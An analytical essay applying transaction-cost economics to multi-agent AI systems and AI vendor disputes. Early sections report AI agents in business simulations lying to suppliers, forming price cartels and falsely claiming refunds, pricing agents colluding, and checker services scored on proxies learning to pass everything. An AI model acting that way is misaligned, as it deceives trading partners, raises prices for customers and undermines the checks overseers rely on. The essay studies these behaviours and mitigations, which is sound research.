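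The agents' instructions partly explain this. Online notes headed *Andon Labs* quote the prompt for an earlier version of the competition, which told the models that they were competing and threatened the less profitable ones with shutdown. The models did not need to want money for themselves to lie to a supplier, because the people who set up the simulation had made the bank balance the only measure of success. An agent that bargains for a real company would likewise pursue that company's interest. Hadfield and Koh add that a company may strategically make its agent less eager to agree, since such an agent can get a better deal, and that if every company does this, they may destroy much of the gain from trade.

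The behaviour also varies between models. Several earlier Claude models had formed price cartels and lied about paying refunds. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 only fixed prices, and did so less often. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* then described a return to deceptive bargaining, including a false claim to a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of 12 runs. Training and instructions probably account for most of the difference between models, whereas we would explain the same difference between people by saying that some were honest and others were not.

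Sellers can fix prices without lying or even exchanging messages. In a typical experiment, a few simulated sellers set prices over many rounds and can see what the others charged. Economists compare the results with the competitive price, at which no seller could gain by changing its own price alone. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) summarises earlier work in which language-model agents, given only a short instruction to maximise profit, exceeded this price within a few dozen rounds. Hadfield and Koh discuss a possible reason why simpler learning programs also reach high prices. A program that has seldom tried low prices never learns that undercutting would raise its profit, so prices can stay high without any seller planning it.

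These experiments also test Drexler's list of conditions for collusion, since the sellers are few, meet repeatedly and observe each other's prices. The results on similarity are mixed:

- *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that two equally patient agents keep prices high, while most differences between agents weaken the effect. A difference in model size does not, and can even strengthen it, because the larger model sets a high price and the smaller one follows.
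- *Who Leads and Who Collects* covers markets with more than two sellers, whose agents run on models from different companies. Mixing models did not in itself reduce collusion, and one participant could determine the price level for everybody.

A user who wants diverse services to check each other therefore cannot assume that buying them from different companies is enough. In the first of these studies, patience matters because a patient seller gives up a quick profit to protect later ones. This supports Drexler's main point, since a service that answers once and stops has no later profits to protect.

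Instructions also have large effects. In the same work on fragile collusion, a simple instruction to avoid colluding brought prices down almost to the sellers' costs. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found a weaker effect with DeepSeek-V3.1, where a warning lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Prices came close to that level when Garra reduced the agents' profits by the damages a cartel could expect to pay, and fell furthest when another seller entered the market. These results suggest that instructions can reduce collusion, but that changing the payoffs is more dependable.

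### Copies of one model

Builders often use the same model for several services. If the orchestrator and the checker are copies, they interpret words in much the same way, which reduces the risk of a misunderstanding like the one over "post it". Neither has a career or a department to protect from the other. But copies can still have different goals, as when one bargains for a buyer and another for a seller, and both may be equally ready to lie. And when two similar pricing agents keep prices high together, customers pay more.

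Copies also make the same mistakes. Earlier, two independent reviewers each approved 30 per cent of bad projects, so only 9 per cent got past both. If the reviewers' errors have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means that they are independent and 1 that they are identical, the share of bad projects that get past both is

0.3² + ρ × 0.3 × 0.7.

If the two reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, both err in 19.5 per cent of cases. If their errors are identical, both err in 30 per cent of cases, so the second reviewer adds nothing. Hadfield and Koh are concerned about the same effect across the economy, because if many firms use copies of one agent, its mistakes do not cancel out. They note that automated trading probably worsened the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when US share prices fell by about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.

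However, part of a model's error can come from what it has just been doing. When Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from its incident one piece at a time, without the preceding history, they were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. A second copy can therefore be a useful checker if it sees the work afresh. Anthropic also tried a monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning, which led it to conclude that the surroundings were simulated. In the contract-review system, this is a reason to give the checker the clause and the original contract but not the drafter's arguments for the new wording.

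### Which of the four cases fits?

The case of the two sisters, who have the same goal and the same information, hardly describes separate services, because dividing the work usually divides the information. It better describes a single agent that has all the information.

The contract-review system is usually closest to the case of the assistant and her boss, who want the same thing but know different things. Its builders can keep it there by scoring every service on whether the final contract is right and by giving each one a task that ends with its answer. If they score the services separately, the goals diverge. A drafter scored on writing short clauses and a checker scored on reporting few errors will together produce poor contracts, which is a case of different goals without guile because neither misleads the other. Hadfield and Koh mention an experiment in which programs that learn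 from rewards cooperated better once they could write formal contracts with each other. The programs would not have needed those contracts if they had shared a goal.

It is sensible to assume guile in an agent that bargains with outsiders for months and is scored only on profit. Guile is also possible, though probably less frequent, when a service reports on its own work and nobody checks the report against the work. In practice, the research write-ups belong with this second case, because the reader needs to make the same checks whether or not the models meant to mislead.

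In Williamson's theory, buyers cannot tell in advance which suppliers will cheat. Buyers of AI services can run a service a thousand times on cases with known answers before they rely on it, which no employer can do with a job applicant. But good test results may not carry over to real work. Anthropic's testing before release did not reveal the behaviour in its four incidents, because it had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. The company selling a service will often know more about such gaps than the buyer does, and it has profits to protect.

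## Does opportunism return through the companies that own the services?

The drafter in the contract-review system has no use for money, but a vendor that rents it out does. The vendor sets the price, decides which version of the drafter runs, and can stop supplying it. A company that depends on this vendor is exposed to the risk of opportunism that Williamson worried about, even if the drafter always works honestly and as well as it can.

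### Two layers

The boundaries between services in an AI system need not match the boundaries between owners, where one company pays another:

| | The company owns the system | The company rents the system |
|---|---|---|
| **Several services** | Work can go wrong at each hand-off, but no supplier can change the terms | Work can go wrong at each hand-off, and each vendor can change its terms |
| **One agent** | No hand-offs and no vendor | No hand-offs, but one vendor controls all four capabilities |

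Bundling can therefore make a company more dependent on a single vendor.

If one company owns every service, raising the drafter's price would only move money between its own accounts. Williamson's theory applies in its original form between separate companies, because they have incomplete contracts, specific investments and profits of their own.

Suppose the company has spent $60,000 fitting its system to one vendor's model. It has rewritten the instructions, planted errors in trial contracts and taught its lawyers which mistakes this model tends to make. Switching to an equally good rival at the same price would mean redoing $40,000 of that work. The vendor can therefore charge up to $40,000 extra in total, over the time the company expects to stay, before switching becomes cheaper.

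The vendor can exploit this without raising the price. It can threaten to withdraw access, or retire the version that the company tested and offer only a more expensive one. It may also retire a version for honest reasons, since old models cost money to run. If the vendor supplies the orchestrator, it can send work to its own legal researcher even when a competitor's is better, and the company may never notice.

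Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, describe this last danger from the competing researcher's side. Even if anyone may connect a tool, whoever runs the orchestrator decides which tools it finds, how it ranks them and when it replaces them with its own. A supplier that has adapted its product to one orchestrator has made a specific investment, and the orchestrator's owner can take part of that investment's value.

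Some price increases look like hold-up but shrink when the customer threatens to leave. According to The Next Web's *The AI coding fight just moved from the model to the harness*, an IT consulting firm paid about $200,000 in the year to May for 800 licences to Cursor, an AI tool for programmers. At renewal, Cursor asked for roughly $1.5 million for the same usage. The firm bargained this down to $250,000. An executive at another customer, the drug maker Sanofi, said he might not renew because he got a better deal from Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool.

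The consulting firm ended up paying only a quarter more, which suggests it was not heavily locked in. Cursor also had an ordinary reason to charge more. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* puts Cursor's gross margin at about minus 20 per cent, meaning it spent about $1.20 serving customers for every dollar they paid.

### Windsurf and Anthropic

Windsurf, another AI programming tool, lost most of its access to Anthropic's Claude models in June 2025, days after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the company for $3 billion. Windsurf wrote in its *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), which its later owner Cognition now publishes, that Anthropic had given it less than a week's notice, that it had always been willing to pay, and that such conduct would harm many others in the industry.

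The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) gives Anthropic's side. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed that the reported takeover was the main reason for the cut, and said it "would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also mentioned a shortage of computing power and a preference for lasting partnerships.

A vendor that holds up a customer wants something in return for continuing to supply it. Neither account mentions such a demand, so market power is a better explanation. Anthropic had its own programming tool and did not want to supply a direct competitor. Later events also fit this explanation. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through, and Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, bought it instead. By 16 July, Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's shortage of computing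 power may also have eased by then, but the change of buyer removed its main objection.

Windsurf was less dependent on Claude than its complaint suggests. Users could still reach the models through their own Anthropic accounts, and Windsurf offered a Google model at a discount. In TechTalks' *Windsurf navigates AI's model-application war with Devin, renewed Anthropic pact* (2025), a Windsurf executive said that usage did not fall significantly, although users' most common request was to restore Claude. He had an interest in making the damage sound small, but if he was right, few of Windsurf's customers had made investments that would lose most of their value without Claude.

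### Why Cursor trained its own models

Cursor faced a longer-lasting version of Windsurf's problem. The Decoder's *Cursor takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Composer 2* explains that Cursor's prices, quality and margins depended on suppliers that sold competing tools to the same customers. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Code subscription may consume up to $5,000 in compute* cites a Cursor analysis that found a $200 monthly subscription to Claude Code could use up to $2,000 of computing in 2025. Someone who had seen other analyses put the later figure at about $5,000. Cursor had to pay for the models it used, so it would have struggled to match such an offer.

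This is a price squeeze, in which a supplier sells an input to a competitor while subsidising its own finished product. It would hurt even a newcomer that had invested nothing in the relationship, so it is an exercise of market power, not a hold-up. The figures come from a competitor and people familiar with its business. Cursor also subsidised its own users, though less heavily.

Cursor released its first Composer model for programming in late 2025. According to kwokchain's *Cursor and SpaceX* (2026), Cursor first gave extra training to an open-source model, did more of the training itself for Composer 2, and then began to train models from scratch. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a Cursor researcher explained this by comparing a model to a storage drive with limited space, which Cursor wanted to use for the things it cared about. A company might do the same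 for that reason even if its suppliers were perfectly trustworthy.

### SpaceX buys Cursor

In April 2026, Cursor announced a partnership with SpaceX, which owned the AI developer xAI, and said that a shortage of computing power was holding back its model training. According to Tech Jack Solutions, which cites press reports and SpaceX's prospectus, SpaceX could either buy Cursor later in the year for $60 billion or pay it $10 billion for the joint work. The $10 billion payment was a safeguard for Cursor, which would be paid for its investment if SpaceX didn't buy it.

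SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Cursor said it sold because access to SpaceX's computers would let it build better and cheaper models. Sacra adds that xAI wanted Cursor's large record of programmers' edits to train its own models.

This looks more like coordination than hold-up, but the need for computing power does not by itself explain why SpaceX had to own Cursor. The VC Corner's *SpaceX Just Filed the Biggest IPO in History* reports that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent computing power from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and that either side can leave on 90 days' notice. Cursor could have rented computing power too. The programmers' data is closer to Williamson's problem, because Cursor could hardly take it back once SpaceX had used it in training. If the companies had stayed separate, they would have had to agree beforehand on everything SpaceX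 might do with the data. Cursor was also losing money and needed an owner that could finance it.

### OpenAI threatens to leave, and stays

The purchase worried another supplier, OpenAI. On 28 August, it announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would not provide its future models. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited period after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Twitter had broken a contract after Elon Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. Twitter and xAI both belonged to SpaceX by then.

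When 12 November came, OpenAI extended the access. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two companies announced a new agreement on 2 December, just after SpaceX had renamed the tool Grok Build. OpenAI would supply its whole GPT-6 family, and the agreement strengthened protections for the use of its models and their outputs.

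All three explanations have something in their favour:

- **Hold-up.** OpenAI threatened to withdraw after SpaceX had spent $60 billion, and came away with better terms.
- **Market power.** The market researcher IDC (2026) pointed out that the withdrawal would strengthen Codex, OpenAI's own programming tool, by removing a leading alternative way to use OpenAI's models.
- **Protection against the buyer.** A supplier of AI models gives away something valuable with every answer, because a customer can use the answers to train a competing model. OpenAI feared that SpaceX would break its promises, which is opportunism in Williamson's sense, and had written a right to cancel into the contract before the danger arose.

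The outcome fits the last explanation best. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to weaken a rival tool, it could have let Cursor's access end, but it kept supplying Cursor under stricter rules. SpaceX also had alternatives. Programmers could have used OpenAI's models through their own accounts, and *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026) noted that Cursor and SpaceX already had a jointly developed model, Grok 4.5. But *OpenAI Reverses Course and Keeps Its Models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Faisal, 2026) reports that neither company disclosed the financial terms, so OpenAI may also have obtained a higher price.

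Constantin also pointed out that European rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who leave a provider but not those whose provider stops serving them.

Anthropic had refused to supply Windsurf under OpenAI's ownership, but according to IDC it kept supplying Cursor under SpaceX's. By then Anthropic was also renting computers from SpaceX, so each company could hurt the other by ending its side of the trade. Williamson considered such two-way trade a safeguard, though the two companies may not have planned it as one.

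### Will cheap bargaining make firms unnecessary?

These disputes all concern companies that already depend on each other. AI agents might also make it much easier to find and deal with new partners. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents buying and selling for people or companies could learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and check compliance very cheaply. Coase argued that firms exist because these tasks are costly, so companies might come to buy much of what they now make.

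Their chapter surveys likely effects rather than modeling them formally. It also covers effects in the opposite direction. For example, because job applications now take less effort, many employers report receiving several times as many as in earlier years. Employers have more to read and learn less from each application.

Shahidi and colleagues treat opportunism mainly as a problem between an agent and the person it represents. They divide agent design into finding out what that person wants and making sure the agent acts on it. The second part includes the old problem of self-interested agents who shirk. An agent can also fail without shirking, because people cannot state all their preferences or because it misunderstands what they said. Shahidi and colleagues expect better models to reduce misunderstandings, but people may still have difficulty stating their preferences.

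However, lower bargaining costs do not remove hold-up. In the honest renegotiation over the document reader, the supplier lost money even though the talks cost nothing.

AI could help more by making investments less specific. If a coding agent cut the cost of tuning the document reader from 100 to 20, the supplier could accept the shipping company's forced price of 50, pay the running cost of 20 and still gain 10, so it would no longer need a safeguard. Agents that rewrite instructions and repeat tests would also reduce the contract-review company's cost of changing vendors, currently 40, and so weaken the vendor's power over it.

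### Who answers for the result

Responsibility for work may not move between companies as easily as the work itself. Hydari and Muzaffar distinguish the interface boundary, where a user starts a task and software passes it on, from the accountability boundary, where somebody reviews the result, keeps the evidence and signs for it. AI orchestrators can move the interface boundary without moving the accountability boundary.

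They predict how companies will divide the work from two features of the task: the cost of checking that the output is right and defensible, and whether responsibility for it can pass to somebody else by contract or under professional rules. In the contract-review system, an outside reader's list of clauses is easy to check, so the company can buy the reader as a component. An opinion on whether a clause is enforceable costs much more to check, and a lawyer may have to answer for it, so the review and the signature stay together in one organisation. A company can also do both, by letting outside services write drafts while its own lawyers approve the final text.

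Hydari and Muzaffar's theory is conceptual. They illustrate it with examples from fields such as auditing and medicine but do not test it on data. Most of the theory does not depend on opportunism. An honest vendor's researcher may still be wrong about Swiss law, and the company must be able to show why it relied on the answer. Self-interest makes the problem worse, because a vendor that bears no responsibility for mistakes has less reason to prevent them.

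Hydari and Muzaffar add a cost that falls on the customer, which they call rule debt. Suppose an employee tells the orchestrator to accept any liability cap above $500,000 without review. The instruction is now company policy, but nobody has tested it, recorded its changes or compared it with the official rules. The company remains responsible for every contract the rule lets through.

### Building software with coding agents

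A company that fears its vendors can now build more of its own software. Investors took this possibility seriously enough that an index of US software companies fell by about 25 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. In *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, Klotz (2026) combined transaction-cost economics with an assessment of coding agents to ask how far companies would shift from buying software to building it. He considered seven factors, including cost, asset specificity, dependence on a vendor and legal compliance.

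Klotz concluded that fears for the software industry were overstated for most kinds of business software. By a common estimate, 60 to 80 per cent of a program's lifetime cost comes after its initial development. If development accounts for 30 per cent and a coding agent cuts that cost by nine-tenths, the total falls by only 27 per cent. Vendors can also use the same agents to improve their products.

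Klotz found the best case for building in simple, common tools and in software that sets a company apart from its competitors. Williamson's theory predicts that companies will build the distinctive software but not the common tools, which involve no specific investment. The case for building common tools is that building has become cheap. Klotz expected companies to go on buying regulated and critical systems, because vendors can spread the cost of compliance over many customers. This is compatible with Hydari and Muzaffar's argument, since a bank can buy certified software and still have its own staff approve the decisions.

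The opportunism in Klotz's analysis is the familiar risk of hold-up by a vendor, which building software in-house no longer removes completely. Klotz argues that building with coding agents is a hybrid of hierarchy and market, because the company owns the code but depends on an outside AI supplier.

How much power this gives the supplier depends on whether the software needs the supplier's model to run. An ordinary invoicing program written by a coding agent keeps running if the supplier withdraws, and another supplier's agent can maintain it. But if the company builds a contract-review system around a rented model, the supplier can stop the system by ending access, even though the company owns all the code.

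## Which predictions of the theory survive among services without self-interest?

A vendor can exploit its customers' dependence to increase its profits. The services inside one system may lack that motive. Suppose the contract-review company owns its reader, researcher, drafter, checker and orchestrator, and scores all of them on whether the final contract is right. They share a goal, but each sees only part of the file, like the assistant who misread "post it".

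Since the company already owns everything, Williamson's predictions about making and buying need translating. Bundling the capabilities in one agent corresponds to vertical integration, and leaving them in separate services corresponds to buying from a supplier. Most of his reasons involve opportunism, but without it a prediction may still hold for a different reason. The last column of the table covers the case where the services have no shared goal and the builders score each one on its own proxy objective.

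| Prediction for firms | Reason in the theory | Services with one shared goal | Services with different proxy objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific investment leads to integration | A partner can hold up whoever invested | Fails, though lasting pairings remain | Too little investment can return |
| Uncertainty favours integration | Gaps in the contract lead to haggling | Survives for another reason: changed work needs new instructions | Stronger, because the scores need changing too |
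| Frequent dealings favour integration | Many deals spread the cost of a special arrangement | May reverse: many uses pay for a good interface | Less certain, because repetition also rewards flaws in the score |
| Hard-to-measure quality favours integration | A seller can hide poor work | Checking remains, but it may favour separate services | Separate checks help only if the checkers' scores are sound |
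| Deposits and penalties support trade | They make promises believable | Fails | Penalties return as part of the score |
| Weak incentives and bureaucracy limit a firm's size | People inside a firm pursue their own interests | Fails, though limits on attention remain | Partly returns |
| Authority settles disputes | A common boss ends the haggling | Survives only for breaking ties | Survives more widely |

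### Specific investments

Williamson expressed his central prediction by comparing two costs that depend on asset specificity, k. M(k) is the cost of managing a transaction through the market, and β(k) is the cost of managing it inside the firm. When nothing is specific, the market's strong incentives make it cheaper, so M(0) < β(0). The market's cost rises faster with specificity because two companies that depend on each other have to agree on every change, so M′(k) > β′(k). For example, if M(k) = 1 + 2k and β(k) = 4 + ½k, the costs are equal at k = 2. The firm buys the component when k is below 2 and makes it when k is above 2.

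Self-interest explains most of both assumptions. Weak incentives raise a firm's costs because people take less care when they keep less of the gain. Companies are slow to agree on changes because each wants a larger share of the gain. If the two arrangements differed in no other way, the curves for services with a shared goal would coincide, and specificity would favour neither.

The tuned document reader, which cost 100 to tune and 20 to run and was worth 180 to the shipping company, gives the same result. When the two companies honestly renegotiated, the supplier's share depended on x, the most that any other customer would pay:

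½(180 − 20) + ½(x − 20) = 70 + x/2.

The supplier invests only if this covers the 100 it spends on tuning, so x must be at least 60. Suppose instead that the reader and the system that uses it care only about their total gain.

| Best outside offer (x) | Supplier's share after renegotiation | Joint gain if each side wants its own share | Joint gain with a shared goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 0, because the supplier refuses to invest | 60 |
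| 50 | 95 | 0, because the supplier refuses to invest | 60 |
| 100 | 120 | 60 | 60 |

With a shared goal, the internal price could be 50, 130 or zero, and the total gain would still be 180 − 120 = 60. The investment therefore goes ahead, as it would if one agent did all the work. The investment is most specific in the top row and least specific in the bottom row, but this no longer affects the decision. Specificity alone therefore does not predict whether to bundle.

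Specificity still affects how long a pairing lasts. If a new reader would save 2 a month in running costs but needs another 100 of tuning, the change takes fifty months to pay for itself, and a sensible owner may keep the old reader. The fundamental transformation still takes place, since many readers were suitable before the tuning and only one is attractive afterwards. But no service gains by exploiting it. The owner still risks losing the investment if the shipping contracts stop coming. That risk affects whether tuning a reader is worthwhile at all, but it is the same for a separate reader and a bundled one.

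Some switching costs are also lower for software than for people. Williamson listed skills among his four kinds of specific asset, along with locations, equipment, and capacity built for one customer. An employer loses a worker's specialized skill when the worker leaves, but a company that owns a tuned model can store it, try a replacement, and go back to the original.

None of this is evidence against the prediction for firms, which have interests to protect. Klotz cites a review of 191 articles on information systems outsourcing that found asset specificity among the most consistent predictors of how companies arranged the work.

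### Uncertainty

Williamson separated several sources of uncertainty. Some uncertainty comes from chance events and changes in taste, and some comes from poor communication, when people who make related decisions cannot find out each other's plans. The economist Tjalling Koopmans thought poor communication was at least as important as chance. Williamson added behavioural uncertainty, which arises when people conceal or distort their plans to gain an advantage.

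Removing opportunism removes only behavioural uncertainty. Services that share a goal can still lack information about each other's decisions, and a change in the work still has to reach every service it affects.

Suppose a new law requires every supplier contract to include a clause on deleting personal data. The reader must look for existing clauses, the researcher must cover the new law, the drafter must write the clause, and the checker must test it. If writing and testing new instructions costs $300 per service, the change costs $1,200. Changing and retesting one agent that does all four jobs might cost $500. But a court ruling that affects only the researcher's work would cost $300 to handle with separate services and still $500 with the single agent, because its builders must check that the new instructions haven't disrupted its other work.

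With these figures, bundling is cheaper if more than two in nine changes affect all four services and the rest affect only one. Uncertainty therefore still favours integration, but only when changes affect services on both sides of a hand-off, and the reason is now the cost of specifying work again.

That condition differs from the original theory's, in which uncertainty matters mainly for specific assets. Among services, an ordinary reader that any company could buy needs new instructions about data deletion as much as a specially tuned one does, and any replacement would need them too.

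### Frequency

In the original theory, frequent dealings matter because they spread the cost of special arrangements. Companies that rarely deal with each other can use an arbitrator who serves many pairs of companies, and so share the cost with others. Spreading the cost does not depend on opportunism, but the arrangements are mostly protection against it.

Services with a shared goal can spend the money on a better interface instead, meaning a tested description of what each service passes to the next, in what form, and which doubts it must report. Suppose an interface costs $300 to write and test, and reduces the cost of confusion and rework at hand-offs from $5 per contract to $1. A single agent doing all the work has no hand-offs, but costs an extra $2 per contract because it has to keep the whole file in view at every step.

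| Contracts a year | Separate services, no special interface | Separate services with a good interface | One agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $100 | $320 | $40 |
| 500 | $2,500 | $800 | $1,000 |

Here, bundling is best for rare work, and separate services are best above 300 contracts a year, which is the reverse of the theory's prediction for firms. The reversal depends on one agent costing more per contract than a well-designed set of hand-offs. Otherwise, bundling would be best at every volume. Frequent changes to the work would also weaken the case for the interface, because the builders would have to keep rewriting it.

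Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, make a related argument about whole markets of AI services. If ten services all connect to each other directly, somebody has to maintain 45 connections, but if they share one protocol, there are only ten. With twenty services, the figures are 190 and twenty. Under a shared protocol, adding a service costs about the same however many there already are, so companies could buy more of their work from small specialists.

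Klein and Wieczorek are founders of a company that builds infrastructure for such systems, so they have an interest in this future, but they state clearly that it depends on the cost of checking a task rising more slowly than the number of services that work on it. Testing each service's output against a standard may meet this condition, because the builders can reuse the tests, but checking whether the outputs fit together may not. Earlier software systems often failed because two services used the same name for a piece of data but gave it different meanings, and a shared protocol does not prevent that. Every contract also needs checking, even though an interface needs writing only once.

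### Quality that is hard to measure

Williamson thought that the costs of measuring quality would not be a problem if nobody exploited private information. One of his examples is the market for uncut diamonds, which the economists Kenney and Klein studied in 1983. Sellers sort the stones into more than two thousand categories, but quality still varies within each one. If buyers could pick freely, they would all spend time searching for the best stones. The sellers therefore offer ready-made lots under special trading rules.

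An honest seller could tell buyers which stones were best, which would save a lot of searching. Buyers would still have to check for honest mistakes.

Software development provides some evidence of how much work this checking can take. Farrag (2026), in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, cites data that the company Faros AI collected from more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98 per cent more sets of code changes, but the time they spent reviewing them rose by 91 per cent and the number of bugs by 9 per cent. Hua (2026), in *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing*, expects checking to become the main constraint on office work generally, as AI makes text easy to produce.

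Bundling may make checking harder. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz gave the example of two men who load heavy freight onto a truck together. Nobody can tell from the loaded truck how much each man contributed, so a supervisor has to watch them work. Similarly, a faulty contract from a single agent doesn't show whether the agent misread the original, found the wrong law or drafted badly. Separate services leave a list of clauses and a legal memo that somebody can inspect.

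Suppose each of the four steps has an independent 95 per cent chance of being right. Without checks, 81 per cent of contracts come out right. This rises to 96 per cent if a check after every step corrects 80 per cent of the errors, and to 91 per cent if the company checks only the final contract and corrects half of the faulty ones. In this case, hard-to-measure quality favours separate services. The advantage shrinks if a single agent saves its intermediate work and actually uses that work to produce the final contract.

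### Deposits and penalties

Williamson used a simple model to explain deposits, which he called hostages. A supplier spends 15 on equipment useful to only one buyer and can then make one unit for a further 20. The buyer learns what the unit is worth to her only after the supplier has bought the equipment. Any value between 0 and 100 is equally likely, and she may cancel the order.

If she pays only on delivery, the supplier needs a price p that covers its equipment on average:

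(1 − p/100)(p − 20) = 15.

The lowest price that satisfies this is 50. The buyer therefore cancels whenever the unit is worth less than 50 to her, although making it would cost only 20. The two sides together gain 12.5 on average.

Now suppose the buyer leaves a deposit of 15, which the supplier keeps if the buyer cancels. The supplier can lower its price to 35. Taking delivery costs the buyer 35 and cancelling costs her 15, so she takes the unit whenever it is worth more to her than the difference of 20. This is the efficient decision, and the average joint gain rises to 17.

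Nobody lies in this model, so simple self-interest is enough to make the deposit useful. If the orchestrator and the supplier instead share the goal of the largest total gain, the orchestrator orders the unit whenever the unit is worth more than 20, whatever the internal price. The deposit is then useless, because it would only move money between two accounts of the same company. The supplier does have to tell the orchestrator accurately that production costs 20.

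To limit the damage from mistakes, the company may still require a second approval before it sends out a contract, or prevent the drafter from changing the price. These rules do not depend on the drafter having anything to lose.

### The limits on size

Selective intervention fails in firms because owners and managers have reasons to break their promises to each other. In a system of AI services with a shared goal, the reading service does not neglect maintenance to improve this year's profit, and the orchestrator does not adjust the accounts to take the reading service's share. Weak incentives therefore do not limit the system's growth as they limit a firm's.

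Some costs of bureaucracy also disappear. Williamson thought a company forgives its own departments so readily because employees and outsiders see its decisions as judgements of merit. AI agents are easier to replace because, as Liu (2026) points out in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, a company can copy, reset and redeploy them at little social cost.

Managers can overestimate how much complexity they can handle even without self-interest, and so could an orchestrator. The mistakes that Coase expected to multiply as a firm grows therefore remain. An orchestrator with forty services to choose from may send work to the wrong one, and a single agent with forty capabilities may apply the wrong instructions.

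Outside suppliers may also remain cheaper because they serve many customers. A company that reviews three contracts a year has little reason to build its own system, even if its services would cooperate well.

### Authority

In Williamson's theory, a common owner can change the price and quantity of what one department supplies to another without negotiating a new agreement. Services that share a goal have no terms to negotiate, but they may still need a way to choose the same option. For example, a service that drafts a contract and a service that checks it could use the clause numbers from the old contract or those from the new one. Either works if both services use it, so a rule that the builders fix in advance is enough.

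They may also disagree honestly. Suppose the researcher thinks a clause is probably enforceable and the checker thinks it probably is not, even after sharing their evidence. A wrong decision would cost $500. Another search would cost $40 and raise the chance of a right decision from 60 to 65 per cent, which is worth only $25, so they should stop searching and decide. A rule that the researcher's view prevails on points of law would settle the matter without a boss.

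People may still want to make the final decision for reasons outside the system. Hydari and Muzaffar's accountability boundary is an example, since a lawyer who is accountable for a contract must be able to reject it, even if every service agrees that it is right.

### When each service has its own target

Builders cannot always score every service on the final result. A fault in a contract may take years to appear, and builders cannot tell from a bad outcome which service caused it. So they may give each service a proxy objective instead, and some of the theory's predictions then hold even though no service is self-interested.

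Too little specific investment is one prediction that survives. Suppose the builders score the reader on its internal revenue minus its costs, and the system sets the internal price by splitting the gains, as the two honest companies did. A reader that does the tuning then scores −5, the same loss that the honest supplier faced. Training on this score favours a reader that avoids the tuning, although the company would gain 60 from it. This is much easier to fix than a hold-up between firms, because the owner can change the score without anyone's permission.

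Uncertainty becomes a stronger reason to bundle tasks in one agent. When the law on data deletion changes, the builders must revise the scores as well as the instructions. If they still score the drafter on writing short clauses, it has a reason to leave the new clause out. A single agent scored on the final contract would need only one revision.

A company that uses the services often can compare more results and notice more flaws in a score. But if the services keep learning from the same score, they also have more chances to learn to exploit those flaws. The effect of frequency therefore depends on how often the builders inspect the work and correct the scoring.

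The case for separate checks is especially sensitive to this. If checkers scored on reporting few errors catch only 20 per cent of errors instead of 80, then 85 per cent of contracts come out right, compared with 91 per cent with one sound check at the end.

Penalties also become useful again. A service has no use for a refunded deposit, but deducting points from its score can change what it learns. The deduction has little effect on a service that has finished training and ignores its score, though the builders can still use the score to decide when to replace it.

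Size creates new work for the builders, who have to align each additional score with all the others. Something like the favours managers do for each other can also return. If the builders score both the drafter and the checker on how many clauses pass, both do well when the checker passes everything. The orchestrator then needs the authority to overrule them, not just a rule for breaking ties, because their advice may reflect their scores.

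*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) treats this as the normal case. It argues that self-interested calculation may be an even more natural assumption for AI agents than for people, because developers explicitly train the agents to maximise an objective. It also argues that seeing an agent's internal states would not reliably reveal its intentions. As remedies, it proposes limiting the possible outcomes and rewarding the actions the user wants.

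This analogy is useful where services are scored differently, but a service trained on an objective may not pursue it in use. Scoring the system as a whole can also remove the conflict, which an employer can rarely do completely with people. The conclusions require agents with different objectives and different information, but not self-interest.

### Recent papers that apply the theory to AI

Whether an application of Williamson's scheme needs to assume opportunism depends on who takes part in the transaction. Klotz applies it to companies that buy software from vendors, so his warnings about hold-up need no new justification. Other recent papers apply it to the AI agents themselves, which requires more care because the agents may lack self-interest.

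Liu replaces most of the original costs with "contextual transaction cost", meaning the cost of making information from one agent usable by another. It adds up delays, hand-offs, lost detail, changes in meaning, checking and oversight. Dividing work among agents pays when

ΔGₛ + ΔGₚ + ΔG_d + ΔGᵥ > ΔCTC + ΔK + ΔR.

The terms on the left are the gains from specialisation, parallel work, diversity and verification. Those on the right are the added contextual transaction cost, the added computing cost and the added risk. None of these terms depends on opportunism or measures asset specificity.

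The weakness is the one that critics found in Coase's original idea: whenever dividing the work pays, we can say that the gains must have exceeded the costs. Liu tries to avoid this by measuring costs in simulations and in records of what agents did. However, his measure of efficiency multiplies quality by the chance of success and divides by a figure that rises with these same costs, so an arrangement with many hand-offs scores worse partly by definition.

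*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) similarly treats the repeated sending of background information between agents as an internal transaction cost, which builders must weigh against the gains from specialisation. This trade-off exists even when agents cooperate perfectly. The paper also names the principal-agent problem as a limit on how large such systems can grow, but that limit applies only if the agents have different objectives.

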